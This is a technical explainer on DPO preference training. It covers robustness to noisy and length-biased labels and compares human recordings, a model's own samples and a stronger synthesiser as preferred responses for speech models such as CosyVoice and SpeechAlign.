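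### Why close pairs attract wrong labels

Labellers rarely make mistakes at random. Gao, Alon and Metzler simulated three kinds of error, treating the scores of a "gold" reward model as the truth. Random errors flip each pair's label with the same probability. With stochastic errors, the better response is labelled as preferred with probability σ(Δr/γ), where Δr is the gap in gold reward and γ sets the amount of noise. With Gaussian errors, separate random noise with standard deviation δ is added to each response's score, and the response with the higher total is labelled as preferred. The table shows the chance of a wrong label for γ = 1 and δ = 1.

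| Reward gap | Stochastic errors | Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 44% |
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% |

When two responses are nearly equal in quality, a small error in judging them can reverse their order. This mistake may matter little to a user, but standard DPO initially gives the pair the same weight as one with an obvious difference in quality.

With γ = 1, the stochastic rule is the Bradley–Terry model, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's setup, labels that followed this model exactly would disagree with the gold order in 20–25% of the summary pairs and 25–30% of the dialogue pairs. DPO's derivation therefore allows for much disagreement if it becomes rarer as the quality gap grows, but not for random mistakes on easy pairs.

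### How much noise DPO can tolerate

Gao, Alon and Metzler used these rules to flip between 5% and 50% of the labels. They sampled eight responses per prompt from T5-Large (770 million parameters) and grouped them into four random pairs. After DPO, they used the gold reward model to compare the trained model's responses with those of the SFT model.

Below a noise rate of 30%, ten extra percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%. The three kinds of error had similar effects at the same rate. A larger β didn't help in general.

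Removing doubtful pairs helped against stochastic and Gaussian errors. Gao, Alon and Metzler estimated confidence in a pair as σ(Δr), where Δr is the reward gap, and kept pairs above 0.8, or a gap of about 1.39. This improved the results even though it removed more than half of the data, but a threshold of 0.99 left too few pairs. Filtering didn't help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones.

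These filtering results are probably optimistic because the filter used the gold reward model. In practice, dataset builders have only imperfect labellers, which can be confidently wrong. The experiment also used models that are small by current standards.

### Label smoothing and other corrections

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as possibly wrong. It uses label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers, with an assumed error rate ε:

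$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

The loss is lowest when the margin m equals log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1. If the margin is larger than this, training reduces it, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović trained with ε = 0.25, which gives a target margin of 1.10.

Chowdhury and colleagues' alternative, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it:

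$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The gradient weights show the difference most clearly. They simplify to σ(−m) − ε for cDPO and σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. With ε = 0.2, they are:

| Margin according to the label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |

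cDPO weakens the push from every pair by the same amount, regardless of whether its label is right. rDPO strengthens every push, so that the more numerous correct labels cancel the effect of the flipped ones on average. If ε is the true flip rate, the average push equals that of ordinary DPO on clean labels. But for a pair that occurs only once, the rDPO loss falls without limit as the margin grows, so it does nothing to stop a model from memorising a wrong label.

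Experiments give conflicting results on whether smoothing helps. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) measured how often trained models ranked preference pairs correctly. Flipping 40% of the training labels reduced this accuracy from 63.6% to 55.2% for DPO and from 63.5% to 55.3% for cDPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested a version of cDPO with a separate degree of certainty for each pair. On a planning task with 30% of labels flipped, this version had a win rate of 70.6% against the language model PaLM 2-L, and DPO had 79.6%. But *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline on safety data as the share of flipped labels rose to 30%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found them moderately more resilient than DPO when flips depended on the pair.

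Smoothing can worsen results even when nobody adds noise to the labels. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback with its original labels and tested them on seven sets of prompts. cDPO lost to ordinary DPO in 18 of the 21 comparisons. One possible reason is that smoothing weakens the training signal from correctly labelled pairs as well as from wrongly labelled ones.

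Their own method, PLC-DPO, tries to tell the pairs apart. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, it compares each pair's margin with the average. A pair far above average keeps its label, one far below has its label mostly reversed, and one in between is pushed somewhat towards a margin of zero. With 30% of labels flipped, a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way still won 61.9% of comparisons against a DPO model trained on the original labels. The win rates of four of the five other methods fell to between 27% and 39%. The test had only 80 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about five points.

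A method that uses the policy to correct labels can also reinforce the policy's mistakes. Cho and colleagues found that, with 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair received a stronger signal for reversal than an unflipped pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. PLC-DPO therefore reverses some correct labels, although its overall results improved.

### The bias towards long answers

Random errors partly cancel out over many pairs, but a bias that labellers share does not. People and judge models both tend to choose longer responses, even when the extra text adds nothing. If longer responses are chosen more often than their quality justifies, training can lower the DPO loss by making long responses more likely.

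Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO greatly exaggerates this bias towards longer responses. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7; in a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet after DPO, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller values of β led to longer answers.

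DPO can train a model to write longer answers than those in its data, just as it produced more headings than the data contained in Geng and colleagues' experiment. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the loss also depends directly on length. Raising the log-ratio by 0.01 per token adds 4 to the total for a 400-token answer but only 2 for a 200-token answer. The paper's correction reduces the influence of the extra tokens, and models trained with it wrote answers 10–40% shorter, with better results.

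Park and colleagues instead add the difference in length to the margin:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big).$$

With α = 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns more from pairs where the labeller preferred the shorter response.

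Adding the length term made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate at the same β, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. Standard DPO can also shorten answers with a large β, but that limits every other change to the model. When Park and colleagues compared models whose answers had similar lengths, those with the length term and a smaller β had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

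Dividing each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens removes the advantage that longer responses get from summing over tokens. Im and colleagues' N-DPO normalises for length, but it also makes other changes to the loss, so its results don't show how much normalisation contributes. Normalisation also leaves the labeller's bias in the data. If 80% of the chosen responses are longer, a model can still learn to favour longer answers.

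Matching lengths addresses the bias in the data itself. A builder can keep only pairs whose two responses are similar in length, or keep equal numbers of pairs in which the longer and the shorter response was preferred, so that length no longer predicts the label. But matching discards pairs, including some in which the longer response was better because it contained something the user needed.

Dataset builders can also instruct a judge model to ignore length, but the right instruction depends on the task. The LLM-jp-4 developers told their judge not to penalise differences in reasoning length, because their models can reason at different levels of effort. They asked it to judge mainly the final answer.

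## Does a human recording make a good preferred response for a speech model?

Text-to-speech developers can also label pairs by their source. Every speech corpus includes human recordings of its texts, and a recording usually sounds better than a synthetic reading of the same text. A developer can encode the recording into speech tokens and use it as the chosen response, with one of the model's own utterances as the rejected one. An early project reported steady gains from such pairs. Later studies found that pairs made entirely from the model's own samples worked better, and in one of them, a model trained on pairs with recordings got almost every syllable wrong.

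### Gains with recordings in SpeechAlign

*SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early project, started from a mismatch inside its speech model. The model's codec describes each frame of sound with eight codes. A language model predicts the first code of every frame from the text, and a second network fills in the other seven with the help of a 3-second clip of the speaker. The second network was trained on the first codes of real recordings, but in use it receives the language model's predictions. It produced speech with a WER of 5.9% and a SIM of 0.93 when given codes from recordings, compared with 7.2% and 0.87 when given the language model's codes.

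Zhang and colleagues hoped to close this gap by making the language model's codes more like those of recordings. They took 50,000 texts and recordings from LibriSpeech, used the recording's first codes as the chosen response and the language model's as the rejected one, and trained the language model with DPO. To check these labels, they turned both responses in 100 pairs back into sound. Listeners preferred the chosen one in 71% of pairs and the rejected one in 8%, and called the rest a tie. The labels required no annotators, yet they were very accurate by the standards of the labellers in the previous section.

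After each round of training, the improved model generated new rejected responses, while the chosen ones still came from recordings. The table gives the results on LibriSpeech, along with WER on VCTK, a corpus whose speakers weren't in the training data. Listeners rated quality and similarity to the speaker from 1 to 5.

| | WER (%) | SIM | Quality rating | Similarity rating | WER on VCTK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
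| Human recordings | 4.0 | – | 4.40 | 4.06 | 2.4 |
| Before DPO | 7.2 | 0.87 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 8.8 |
| More SFT on the recordings | 8.0 | 0.88 | 3.07 | 3.13 | 9.8 |
| DPO, round 1 | 6.7 | 0.88 | 3.20 | 3.33 | 8.5 |
| DPO, round 2 | 6.2 | 0.89 | 3.67 | 3.40 | 8.0 |
| DPO, round 3 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 3.73 | 3.93 | 7.9 |

Imitating the same recordings didn't help (SFT row), so the gain came from contrasting them with synthetic speech. The listener ratings are weaker evidence than the error rates. Allowing for rounding, they are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 ratings per system at most, so a difference of one or two tenths could easily be chance. A smaller language model with 130 million parameters also improved, with its WER falling from 11.4% to 9.3% in the first round.

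A fourth round made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rejected responses had become too similar to the recordings for DPO to learn from their differences. The model may also have had little room to improve. Its WER of 6.0% was already close to the 5.9% that the second network reached with codes from real recordings, although that figure comes from a different sample of texts.

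In another experiment, they trained a reward model on the same pairs of recordings and synthetic speech, then had the language model generate several candidates and kept the one with the highest reward. Listeners rated the results closer to the speaker's voice (3.70, up from 3.20), but WER rose from 7.2% to 8.0% on LibriSpeech and fell from 8.8% to 7.5% on VCTK. A reward model trained to tell recordings from synthetic speech therefore does not reliably favour candidates with the right words.

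SpeechAlign's DPO results show that training on pairs with human recordings as the chosen responses can improve a speech model. Zhang and colleagues never tried the model's own best samples as chosen responses, so the results don't establish that recordings are the best choice.

### Recordings compared with the model's own best samples

Tian and colleagues compared two preference datasets. In one, the chosen response was the human recording and the rejected response was one of the model's ten samples, picked at random. In the other, the chosen and rejected responses were the model's own best and worst samples, ranked by similarity to the speaker's voice. The model's original training had included LibriSpeech, so neither dataset introduced new recordings.

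Pairs made from the model's own samples gave better results on WER, SIM and UTMOS than pairs with a human recording as the preferred response, especially on SIM and UTMOS. Tian and colleagues first used β = 0.1, then tried 1 and 0.01, and the pairs with recordings did worse at every setting. At β = 0.01, training on pairs of its own samples lowered the model's WER from 4.5% to 3.5% and raised its SIM from 0.635 to 0.668.

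The researchers also tracked the share of training pairs with a positive margin, which reached 99.8% after only 20 updates when recordings were the chosen responses. They conclude that recordings and generated speech differ in some trivial way once converted to tokens, so the model can reduce the loss without learning anything that would improve its speech.

A small statistical difference is enough to distinguish recordings from a model's samples. Suppose one code makes up 2% of the codes in recordings but only 1% in samples. At 50 frames per second and one code per frame, ten seconds of speech would contain about ten of them in a recording and five in a sample. Guessing that the recording is the utterance with more of them would be right about 90% of the time. If ten codes differed this much and varied roughly independently, a guess based on all of them would almost never be wrong. Nobody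 could hear the difference, but DPO could lower the loss on nearly every pair by making those ten codes slightly more probable.

Sampling settings alone can create this kind of difference. Tian and colleagues' model drew each code from the 30 most probable candidates, but the codec's encoder has no such limit when it converts a recording. So a recording can contain codes that the model could not have sampled at that point, even if the recording and the model's output sound equally good.

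The figure of 99.8% is the share of pairs with a positive margin, however small, so it doesn't prove that the model had stopped learning. If every margin were 0.1, the share would be 100%, but each pair would still have a weight of 0.475, close to the starting value of 0.5. The figure does show that a single small change to the model separated almost all the pairs, which would be unlikely if the model had learned something different from each pair.

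The two datasets also differed in the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses. On the test sentences, the real speakers' recordings had a slightly lower SIM than the model's average sample, while the best of ten samples averaged 0.722 and the worst 0.520. A recording paired with a random sample therefore had no SIM advantage on average, and in many pairs the rejected response would have scored higher. Pairs of best and worst samples had a wide SIM gap in favour of the preferred response. Training on these pairs also had an advantage in the test, because the same speaker model ranked the training samples and computed the final SIM. Neither point explains the result for WER, on which recordings were clearly better than the average sample.

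*Koel-TTS* (2025), a paper about another speech language model, similarly states that tokens from real speech have a fundamentally different distribution from those a model generates, and that using them in preference pairs introduces inconsistencies that make DPO less effective. Vu and colleagues treat both studies as evidence that recordings bring limited benefits, and argue for assessing a response's value for training separately from its quality.

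Some developers now leave recordings out of their pairs. NVIDIA's *Magpie-TTS Preference Optimization*, a guide to training one of the company's speech models, describes generating six utterances for each prompt and pairing the best with the worst. The method discards the pair if the best utterance has a CER above 1%, so that the model learns from good examples rather than merely less bad ones. This filter serves one purpose of using recordings, which is to guarantee that the chosen response is intelligible.

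### A collapse on laughter, coughs and sighs

The most detailed comparison comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis*. They wanted a model that laughs, coughs or sighs wherever a tag in the text marks the sound. They fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 on 573 hours of Mandarin speech with 18 kinds of tag, and started every DPO run from the resulting model. The model generated eight candidates for each text in about 100 hours of this material.

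They scored the candidates with a speech recogniser that transcribes words and tags non-verbal sounds. Their error rate counts each tag as one symbol, like a syllable. If a text has nine syllables and a laugh, and the speech omits only the laugh, the error rate is 10%. They used the candidate with the lowest error rate as the chosen response and the one with the highest as the rejected response.

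Li and colleagues then varied the pairs. In one version, the chosen response was always a human recording. In a hybrid version, the recording was chosen only if the recogniser gave it a lower error rate than the best candidate. In a third, the rejected response was synthetic speech without any non-verbal sounds. This idea came from earlier work, which had also reported a worse CER after DPO. They trained on each kind of pair for one epoch (one pass over the data), first with DPO alone and then with an added SFT term at a weight of 0.2. The table gives error rates in per cent on 900 test utterances, 50 for each kind of sound.

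| Chosen | Rejected | Loss | All symbols | Non-verbal sounds only | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 3.47 | 32.78 | 2.74 |
| Recording | Worst sample | DPO | 93.42 | 104.89 | 93.20 |
| Recording | Worst sample | DPO + SFT | 9.43 | 39.33 | 8.66 |
| Hybrid | Worst sample | DPO | 65.18 | 75.22 | 64.99 |
| Hybrid | Worst sample | DPO + SFT | 7.64 | 33.22 | 7.00 |
| Best sample | Sample without sounds | DPO | 22.95 | 52.89 | 22.23 |
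| Best sample | Sample without sounds | DPO + SFT | 3.68 | 25.56 | 3.12 |
| Best sample | Worst sample | DPO | 2.59 | 21.33 | 2.09 |
| Best sample | Worst sample | DPO + SFT | 3.03 | 23.00 | 2.52 |

(An error rate can exceed 100% because sounds that the text didn't ask for count as errors too.)

When human recordings were used as the chosen responses, the model lost the ability to read the text aloud. It got fewer than 3 in 100 syllables wrong before training and more than 90 in 100 afterwards. Training with the best and worst of its own samples as the chosen and rejected responses instead cut the overall error rate by a quarter and the errors on non-verbal sounds by a third.

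The model still collapsed when trained on the hybrid pairs, even though every recording in them was more accurate, as measured by the recogniser, than the best of eight samples from the model. Wrong labels, where a recording was marked as preferred but was worse than the model's own speech, therefore cannot explain the collapse.

A collapse can also happen without recordings. The error rate rose to 22.95% when both responses were synthetic and the rejected one was speech without non-verbal sounds. Li and colleagues explain that their model rarely omits a requested sound, so it had little to learn from these rejected responses. That would explain why the model didn't improve, but not why its error rate rose to more than six times what it was before. In these pairs, as in the pairs that used recordings, an easily recognised difference separates nearly every chosen response from its rejected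 one.

### Are the tokens to blame, or the training?

Results so far suggest that recordings differ from the model's samples in ways that DPO can exploit without improving the speech. But Li and colleagues also found that the best pairs stopped working when they trained the model for longer.

| Epochs on best and worst samples | DPO: all symbols, words only (%) | DPO + SFT: all symbols, words only (%) |
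|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.59, 2.09 | 3.03, 2.52 |
| 2 | 31.32, 30.83 | 3.25, 2.78 |
| 3 | – | 3.29, 2.83 |

A second epoch of DPO on the model's own samples also ruined its speech, raising the error rate to nine times its starting level. The same pairs had given the best result after one epoch. DPO was therefore unstable in this set-up whichever pairs it used, and the comparison after one epoch partly measures how soon each dataset causes a collapse.

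The SFT term's effect also points to instability. The term makes the recordings' tokens more probable, and adding it reduced the error rate from 93.42% to 9.43%. It should have increased the error rate if recordings were harmful targets in themselves. The starting model had also learned from recordings in the same corpus, and further SFT without any pairs left its error rate almost unchanged at 3.62%. The harm therefore came from contrasting recordings with the model's own speech, not from imitating them.

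Likelihood displacement would explain this. A rejected sample consists of tokens that the model normally produces, so making it less probable also makes the model's normal speech less probable. If the chosen response is another sample, it contains many of the same patterns, and making them more probable offsets much of this effect. A recording offsets less of it, so both responses can become less probable. Vu and colleagues found that DPO lowered the likelihood of recordings in a CosyVoice model. Li and colleagues didn't report likelihoods, so this is only a plausible explanation for their models.

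Short token sequences may make the problem worse, because each token's probability has to change more to reach the same margin. For ten seconds of speech at β = 0.1, a margin of 5 requires log-ratios that differ on average by 0.2 per token at CosyVoice's rate of 25 tokens per second, but by only 0.0125 per code with Tian and colleagues' codec. In speech, a few wrong tokens can cause the model to make errors for the rest of the sentence. Li and colleagues don't give their value of β, and a value below 0.1 would require even larger changes.

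A model can keep moving in the same direction after it has separated its pairs, and a second epoch gives it more time to do so. Once the margins are large, the weight σ(−m) is close to zero, which shrinks the gradients. But the optimisers commonly used for language models, such as Adam, divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so if all the gradients shrink together, the updates shrink much less.

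But instability can't be the only cause, because the pairs ranked in the same order with and without the SFT term. With the term, the error rate was 9.43% for recordings, 7.64% for the hybrid, 3.68% for samples without non-verbal sounds and 3.03% for the best and worst samples. Tian and colleagues also found that recordings did worse at all three values of β, and they reported no collapse. Most likely, pairs that are easy to separate push the model in an unhelpful direction, and unstable training lets it go much too far.

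### Why recordings could still work in SpeechAlign

The three experiments with published details differ in almost every setting. The error rates in the table come from different languages, texts and recognisers, so they give only a rough idea of how good each model was at the start.

| | SpeechAlign | Tian and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate before DPO (%) | 7.2 | 4.5 | 3.47 |
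| Codes per frame that DPO trains | The first of eight | All eight | One |
| β | 1 | 1, 0.1 and 0.01 | Not given |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.0000003 | 0.000001 |
| Rejected response | One sample | A random sample of ten | The worst sample of eight |
| Comparison | Model before DPO; more SFT | Pairs of the model's own samples | Pairs of the model's own samples |
| Result with recordings | Better than before | Worse than own samples | Collapse |

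The comparison row explains much of the apparent conflict, leaving only the collapse unexplained. Recordings could improve a model, as in SpeechAlign, and still be a worse choice than the model's own best samples, as in Tian and colleagues' experiment.

Imitating the codes of recordings also had a particular benefit for SpeechAlign's language model. A second network, trained on recordings, turned the model's codes into finished speech, so removing even an inaudible difference between its codes and those of recordings could prevent errors at that stage. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the model's internal vectors for its own codes and for those of recordings, the vectors formed two separate clusters before training and a single one afterwards. Tian and colleagues' model predicts all eight codes itself, so it has no such second network. But the lack of a second network can't explain Li and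 colleagues' result, because CosyVoice 2 also passes its tokens to one.

The value of β may matter more. Zhang and colleagues wrote their DPO loss without β, which is the same as setting it to 1. The policy then needs to change only a tenth as much to reach a given margin as it would with β = 0.1, so it stays closer to the reference model even if what it learns is trivial. They also used half the learning rate that Li and colleagues did.

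The number of passes over the data is a less convincing explanation. SpeechAlign's settings, 2,000 updates with 128 pairs each, amount to about five passes over the 50,000 pairs of the first round, but Li and colleagues' model collapsed within one pass when trained on recordings and within two when trained on its own samples.

New rejected responses in each round may also have helped. SpeechAlign improved more in its second and third rounds than in its first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first rejected responses were too much worse than the recordings to be useful, which fits the idea that a model learns little from pairs with an obvious difference. In later rounds, the model's speech was closer to the recordings, so DPO had to use finer differences. However, each round also added 2,000 updates, and the researchers didn't test whether the same amount of training on the original pairs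 would have improved the model as much.

Recordings might have one advantage over the model's own samples when training is repeated, because their quality doesn't depend on the current policy. When Tian and colleagues generated new pairs from a DPO-trained model and used them for a second round of DPO, its WER rose from 3.1% to 5.1% and its SIM fell from 0.663 to 0.631, roughly back to where it had been before any DPO. They tried several times and couldn't improve the model further. SpeechAlign, which used recordings, kept improving for three rounds. The two systems differ too much for a fair comparison, but this is a reason not to dismiss recordings altogether.

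### How to tell the explanations apart

Li and colleagues report error rates only after whole epochs. Testing the model every 20 updates would show whether recordings help at first and then do harm, or do harm from the start. A better test would compare datasets at equal KL divergence from the reference model instead of after an equal number of updates. If recordings and the model's own samples gave similar error rates at the same divergence, the problem would be that recordings move the model too far too quickly. A larger β, a lower learning rate or earlier stopping should then fix it. If recordings already gave higher error rates at a small divergence, they would be moving the model in the wrong direction, and these changes would only delay the harm.

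A second experiment could test whether the codec is responsible. The tokens of a recording come from the codec's encoder, but those of a sample come straight from the language model. Converting each rejected sample to sound and encoding it again would put both responses through the encoder. If DPO then took much longer to separate the pairs, and the model no longer collapsed, the difference in how the tokens were produced would have caused the collapse. If nothing changed, the model must be using differences in the speech itself, such as background noise, breathing or pace.

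A further check would be to swap the labels, making the synthetic sample the chosen response and the recording the rejected one. The pairs would be just as easy to separate, but training would now push up the probability of the model's normal speech. If the model still collapsed, easy separation would be enough to cause the damage. If it kept reading correctly, the damage would depend on using the model's own speech as the rejected response.

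## Can a stronger speech synthesiser supply the preferred responses?

A stronger text-to-speech system is another outside source of chosen responses. It can read any text aloud in a voice copied from a short clip, so a developer doesn't need existing recordings of the sentences. Vu and colleagues compared this source with human recordings under otherwise similar conditions. DPO made the speech model CosyVoice more accurate when the chosen responses came from a stronger synthesiser, and less accurate when they were human recordings.

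### Two students and two experts

Vu and colleagues call the model being trained the student and the outside source the expert. Their students were the first CosyVoice, with 300 million parameters, and GPT-SoVITS v4, another public voice-cloning model. Their experts were LibriTTS, a corpus of people reading English aloud, and Qwen3-TTS, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) reports training on more than 5 million hours of speech, about 30 times as much as *CosyVoice* lists. The Qwen team also used DPO, with pairs based on human feedback, so some of the expert's ability may come from preference training. On the LibriTTS test sentences, the WER was 2.80% for Qwen3-TTS, 3.40% for the human recordings, 3.87% for CosyVoice and 9.50% for GPT-SoVITS.

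Each dataset contained 34,000 to 36,000 pairs, with about 57 hours of chosen speech. In every pair, the expert's reading of a text was the chosen response and the untrained student's reading was the rejected one. Vu and colleagues trained the students' language models for two passes over the pairs, in batches of two. They compared four losses: DPO, APO-zero, NCA and WPO, the DPO variant that gives more weight to pairs typical of the policy. They tested the trained models on LibriTTS and on the English part of the public benchmark SEED TTS Eval (SEED).

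### Putting expert speech into the student's tokens

DPO needs the student's probability for every token of the chosen response, but a student can only assign probabilities to its own kind of token. The expert's speech therefore has to be encoded with the student's tokeniser, which discards much of the detail. Qwen3-TTS represents each second of speech with 12.5 frames of 16 codes, each from a codebook of 2,048 entries, which amounts to 2,200 bits per second. CosyVoice uses a single codebook of 4,096 entries. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* lists versions of CosyVoice's tokeniser with 25 and 50 tokens per second, or 300 and 600 bits per second.

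CosyVoice's tokeniser is the first part of a speech recogniser. During training, the recogniser's remaining layers had to work out the text from the tokens alone, which forces the tokens to preserve the words, though they do so imperfectly. *CosyVoice* reports that inserting the quantiser that produces the tokens raised a small recogniser's WER on clear audiobook recordings only from 2.89% to 3.18%. In the large multilingual recogniser, it raised the WER on a more varied set of English recordings from 9.8% to 15.4%.

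Vu and colleagues encoded expert speech in CosyVoice's tokens and turned it back into sound to measure how much this degraded the speech. The WER of the Qwen speech rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%, still well below the 4.2% of CosyVoice's own speech. (These figures divide all errors by all words, whereas the other WERs in this section average the rates of individual utterances.) Human recordings largely lost their advantage in WER, but their speaker similarity rose from 0.672 to 0.721 and their predicted quality from 4.07 to 4.35, probably because CosyVoice's second stage produces clean sound in the requested voice whatever tokens it receives.

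After re-encoding, the recordings thus scored about the same as CosyVoice's own speech (0.709 for similarity and 4.36 for quality), yet every recording was still labelled as better. When the chosen responses were Qwen speech, they remained more intelligible than the rejected ones.

### The same losses with different experts

The table shows WER (%) on LibriTTS and then on SEED, at β = 0.1.

| Loss | CosyVoice, recordings | CosyVoice, Qwen speech | GPT-SoVITS, recordings | GPT-SoVITS, Qwen speech |
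|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.87, 4.27 | 3.87, 4.27 | 9.50, 4.27 | 9.50, 4.27 |
| DPO | 4.59, 6.33 | 3.27, 2.60 | 18.12, 5.25 | 7.54, 4.46 |
| WPO | 4.81, 6.58 | 3.22, 3.29 | 13.03, 4.58 | 7.59, 4.77 |
| APO-zero | 3.73, 3.70 | 3.32, 2.65 | 11.78, 3.83 | 6.73, 4.00 |
| NCA | 3.76, 3.74 | 3.62, 3.24 | 9.71, 3.97 | 7.20, 4.52 |

DPO raised CosyVoice's error rate on LibriTTS by 0.72 points with the original chosen responses, but lowered it by 0.60 points when Qwen speech replaced them. The difference between the two sources was larger on SEED. With Qwen speech, all four losses improved CosyVoice on both test sets.

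These figures have no confidence intervals, and the experiment didn't repeat the training runs. *CosyVoice* gives a rough estimate of the noise. It generated the LibriTTS test sentences with five random seeds, and the WER had a standard deviation of 0.18 points, which implies about 0.25 for the difference between two such measurements. The changes under DPO are more than twice that, so they are probably real, but the gains of 0.14 and 0.11 points from APO-zero and NCA with recordings could easily be due to chance. This estimate doesn't include variation between training runs.

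Results for GPT-SoVITS are less consistent. On LibriTTS, every loss improved the model with Qwen speech and made it worse with recordings. On SEED, recordings gave a lower WER than Qwen speech with every loss except DPO. Vu and colleagues report the same initial SEED error rate, 4.27%, for two students that differ by more than 5 points on LibriTTS. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so it's safer to compare the trained GPT-SoVITS models with each other than with that starting value.

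A lower WER didn't always come with a closer match to the target voice. Qwen speech had a speaker similarity of 0.780 on the LibriTTS test sentences, but using it for DPO lowered CosyVoice's similarity from 0.731 to 0.712. GPT-SoVITS's similarity rose from only 0.387 to 0.483.

### Why Qwen speech might work better

Qwen speech's remaining advantage in intelligibility is one likely reason. A CosyVoice model that moves towards Qwen speech and away from its own moves towards fewer errors, whereas re-encoded recordings may differ from CosyVoice utterances in ways that have little to do with correct pronunciation. GPT-SoVITS fits this explanation less well, because its speech had nearly three times the recordings' WER, which should have left a useful contrast even after some loss in re-encoding.

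Qwen speech was also more typical of both students' output than recordings were. Before training, CosyVoice gave Qwen speech a geometric mean token probability of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for its own samples and 0.065 for recordings. Qwen speech can be more probable than CosyVoice's own samples because random sampling sometimes picks unusual tokens. GPT-SoVITS gave Qwen speech about four fifths of the average token probability it gave its own samples, and recordings about half.

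A well-chosen synthesiser can thus combine the main advantage of off-policy responses, higher quality, with the main advantage of on-policy ones. The experiments can't separate their effects, because Qwen speech had both advantages over recordings.

An extra weighting scheme complicates the comparison. In all the main experiments, Vu and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by

$$w=4s(1-s),$$

where s is the average token probability of the expert speech divided by that of the student's own utterance, capped at 1. The weight is highest when the expert's tokens are half as probable as the student's. It falls to zero when they are equally probable or more so. A recording with a ratio of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.64, but an utterance by Qwen3-TTS that CosyVoice finds more typical than its own gets no weight at all. Since this was true of Qwen speech on average, training probably ignored many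 of those pairs.

The weighting scheme doesn't seem to have caused the difference between the experts. In one set-up, replacing the scheme with a constant weight lowered the WER after DPO from 4.3% to 4.1% and left the WER after APO-zero at 3.6%. But the two experts may have supplied different numbers of useful pairs, even though the datasets were similar in size.

### What happened at a smaller β

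For CosyVoice with recordings, Vu and colleagues also tried β = 0.01. The last two columns of the table show how the average log-probability per token changed during training, for a fixed set of recordings and for a fixed set of utterances by the untrained student.

| Loss | β | WER (%): LibriTTS, SEED | Change for recordings | Change for student's old speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59, 6.33 | −0.348 | −1.448 |
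| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78, 63.02 | −3.473 | −22.301 |
| WPO | 0.1 | 4.81, 6.58 | −0.295 | −1.191 |
| WPO | 0.01 | 25.57, 49.08 | −3.467 | −8.446 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73, 3.70 | +0.083 | −0.516 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77, 3.77 | +0.056 | −9.243 |
| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76, 3.74 | +0.033 | −0.420 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67, 3.39 | +0.061 | −7.078 |

DPO and WPO ruined the model at the smaller value, while APO-zero and NCA kept it close to its starting point or slightly better.

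The likelihoods show how far DPO had gone past the point where its own loss had anything left to gain. Take a pair of utterances with 250 tokens each, which is five seconds of speech at 50 tokens per second. At β = 0.1, the average changes add up to log-ratios of −87 for the recording and −362 for the student's utterance. The margin is then

$$0.1\times\big(-87-(-362)\big)=27.5,$$

and the weight σ(−m) on the pair's gradient is about one trillionth. The recording has become less probable, and DPO has practically stopped pushing it back up. This is likelihood displacement in a speech model, and it affected every recording in the fixed set.

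A smaller β should postpone saturation, but even at β = 0.01 the changes in the table separate the two log-ratios by about 4,700, which gives a margin of 47. Vu and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which may be why the model kept changing long after it had separated the pairs. It eventually gave the tokens of its old speech an average probability of about one in 60 billion, compared with one in 4,096 for a random choice among CosyVoice's codes.

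Such a fall doesn't have to ruin the speech. At β = 0.01, APO-zero reduced the likelihood of the old utterances more than WPO did, but it left the WER at 3.77%, whereas WPO raised it to 25.57%. The model must have moved to other token sequences that sound about as good, perhaps ones closer to the recordings, which APO-zero had made slightly more probable. A few tokens with near-zero probability may also account for much of the average fall, as Im and colleagues found for text.

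NCA's result was close to what its formula predicts. For 250 tokens at β = 0.1, its average change of +0.033 gives the recording a score of 0.83. NCA's upward and downward pushes balance at a nearby score of 0.69.

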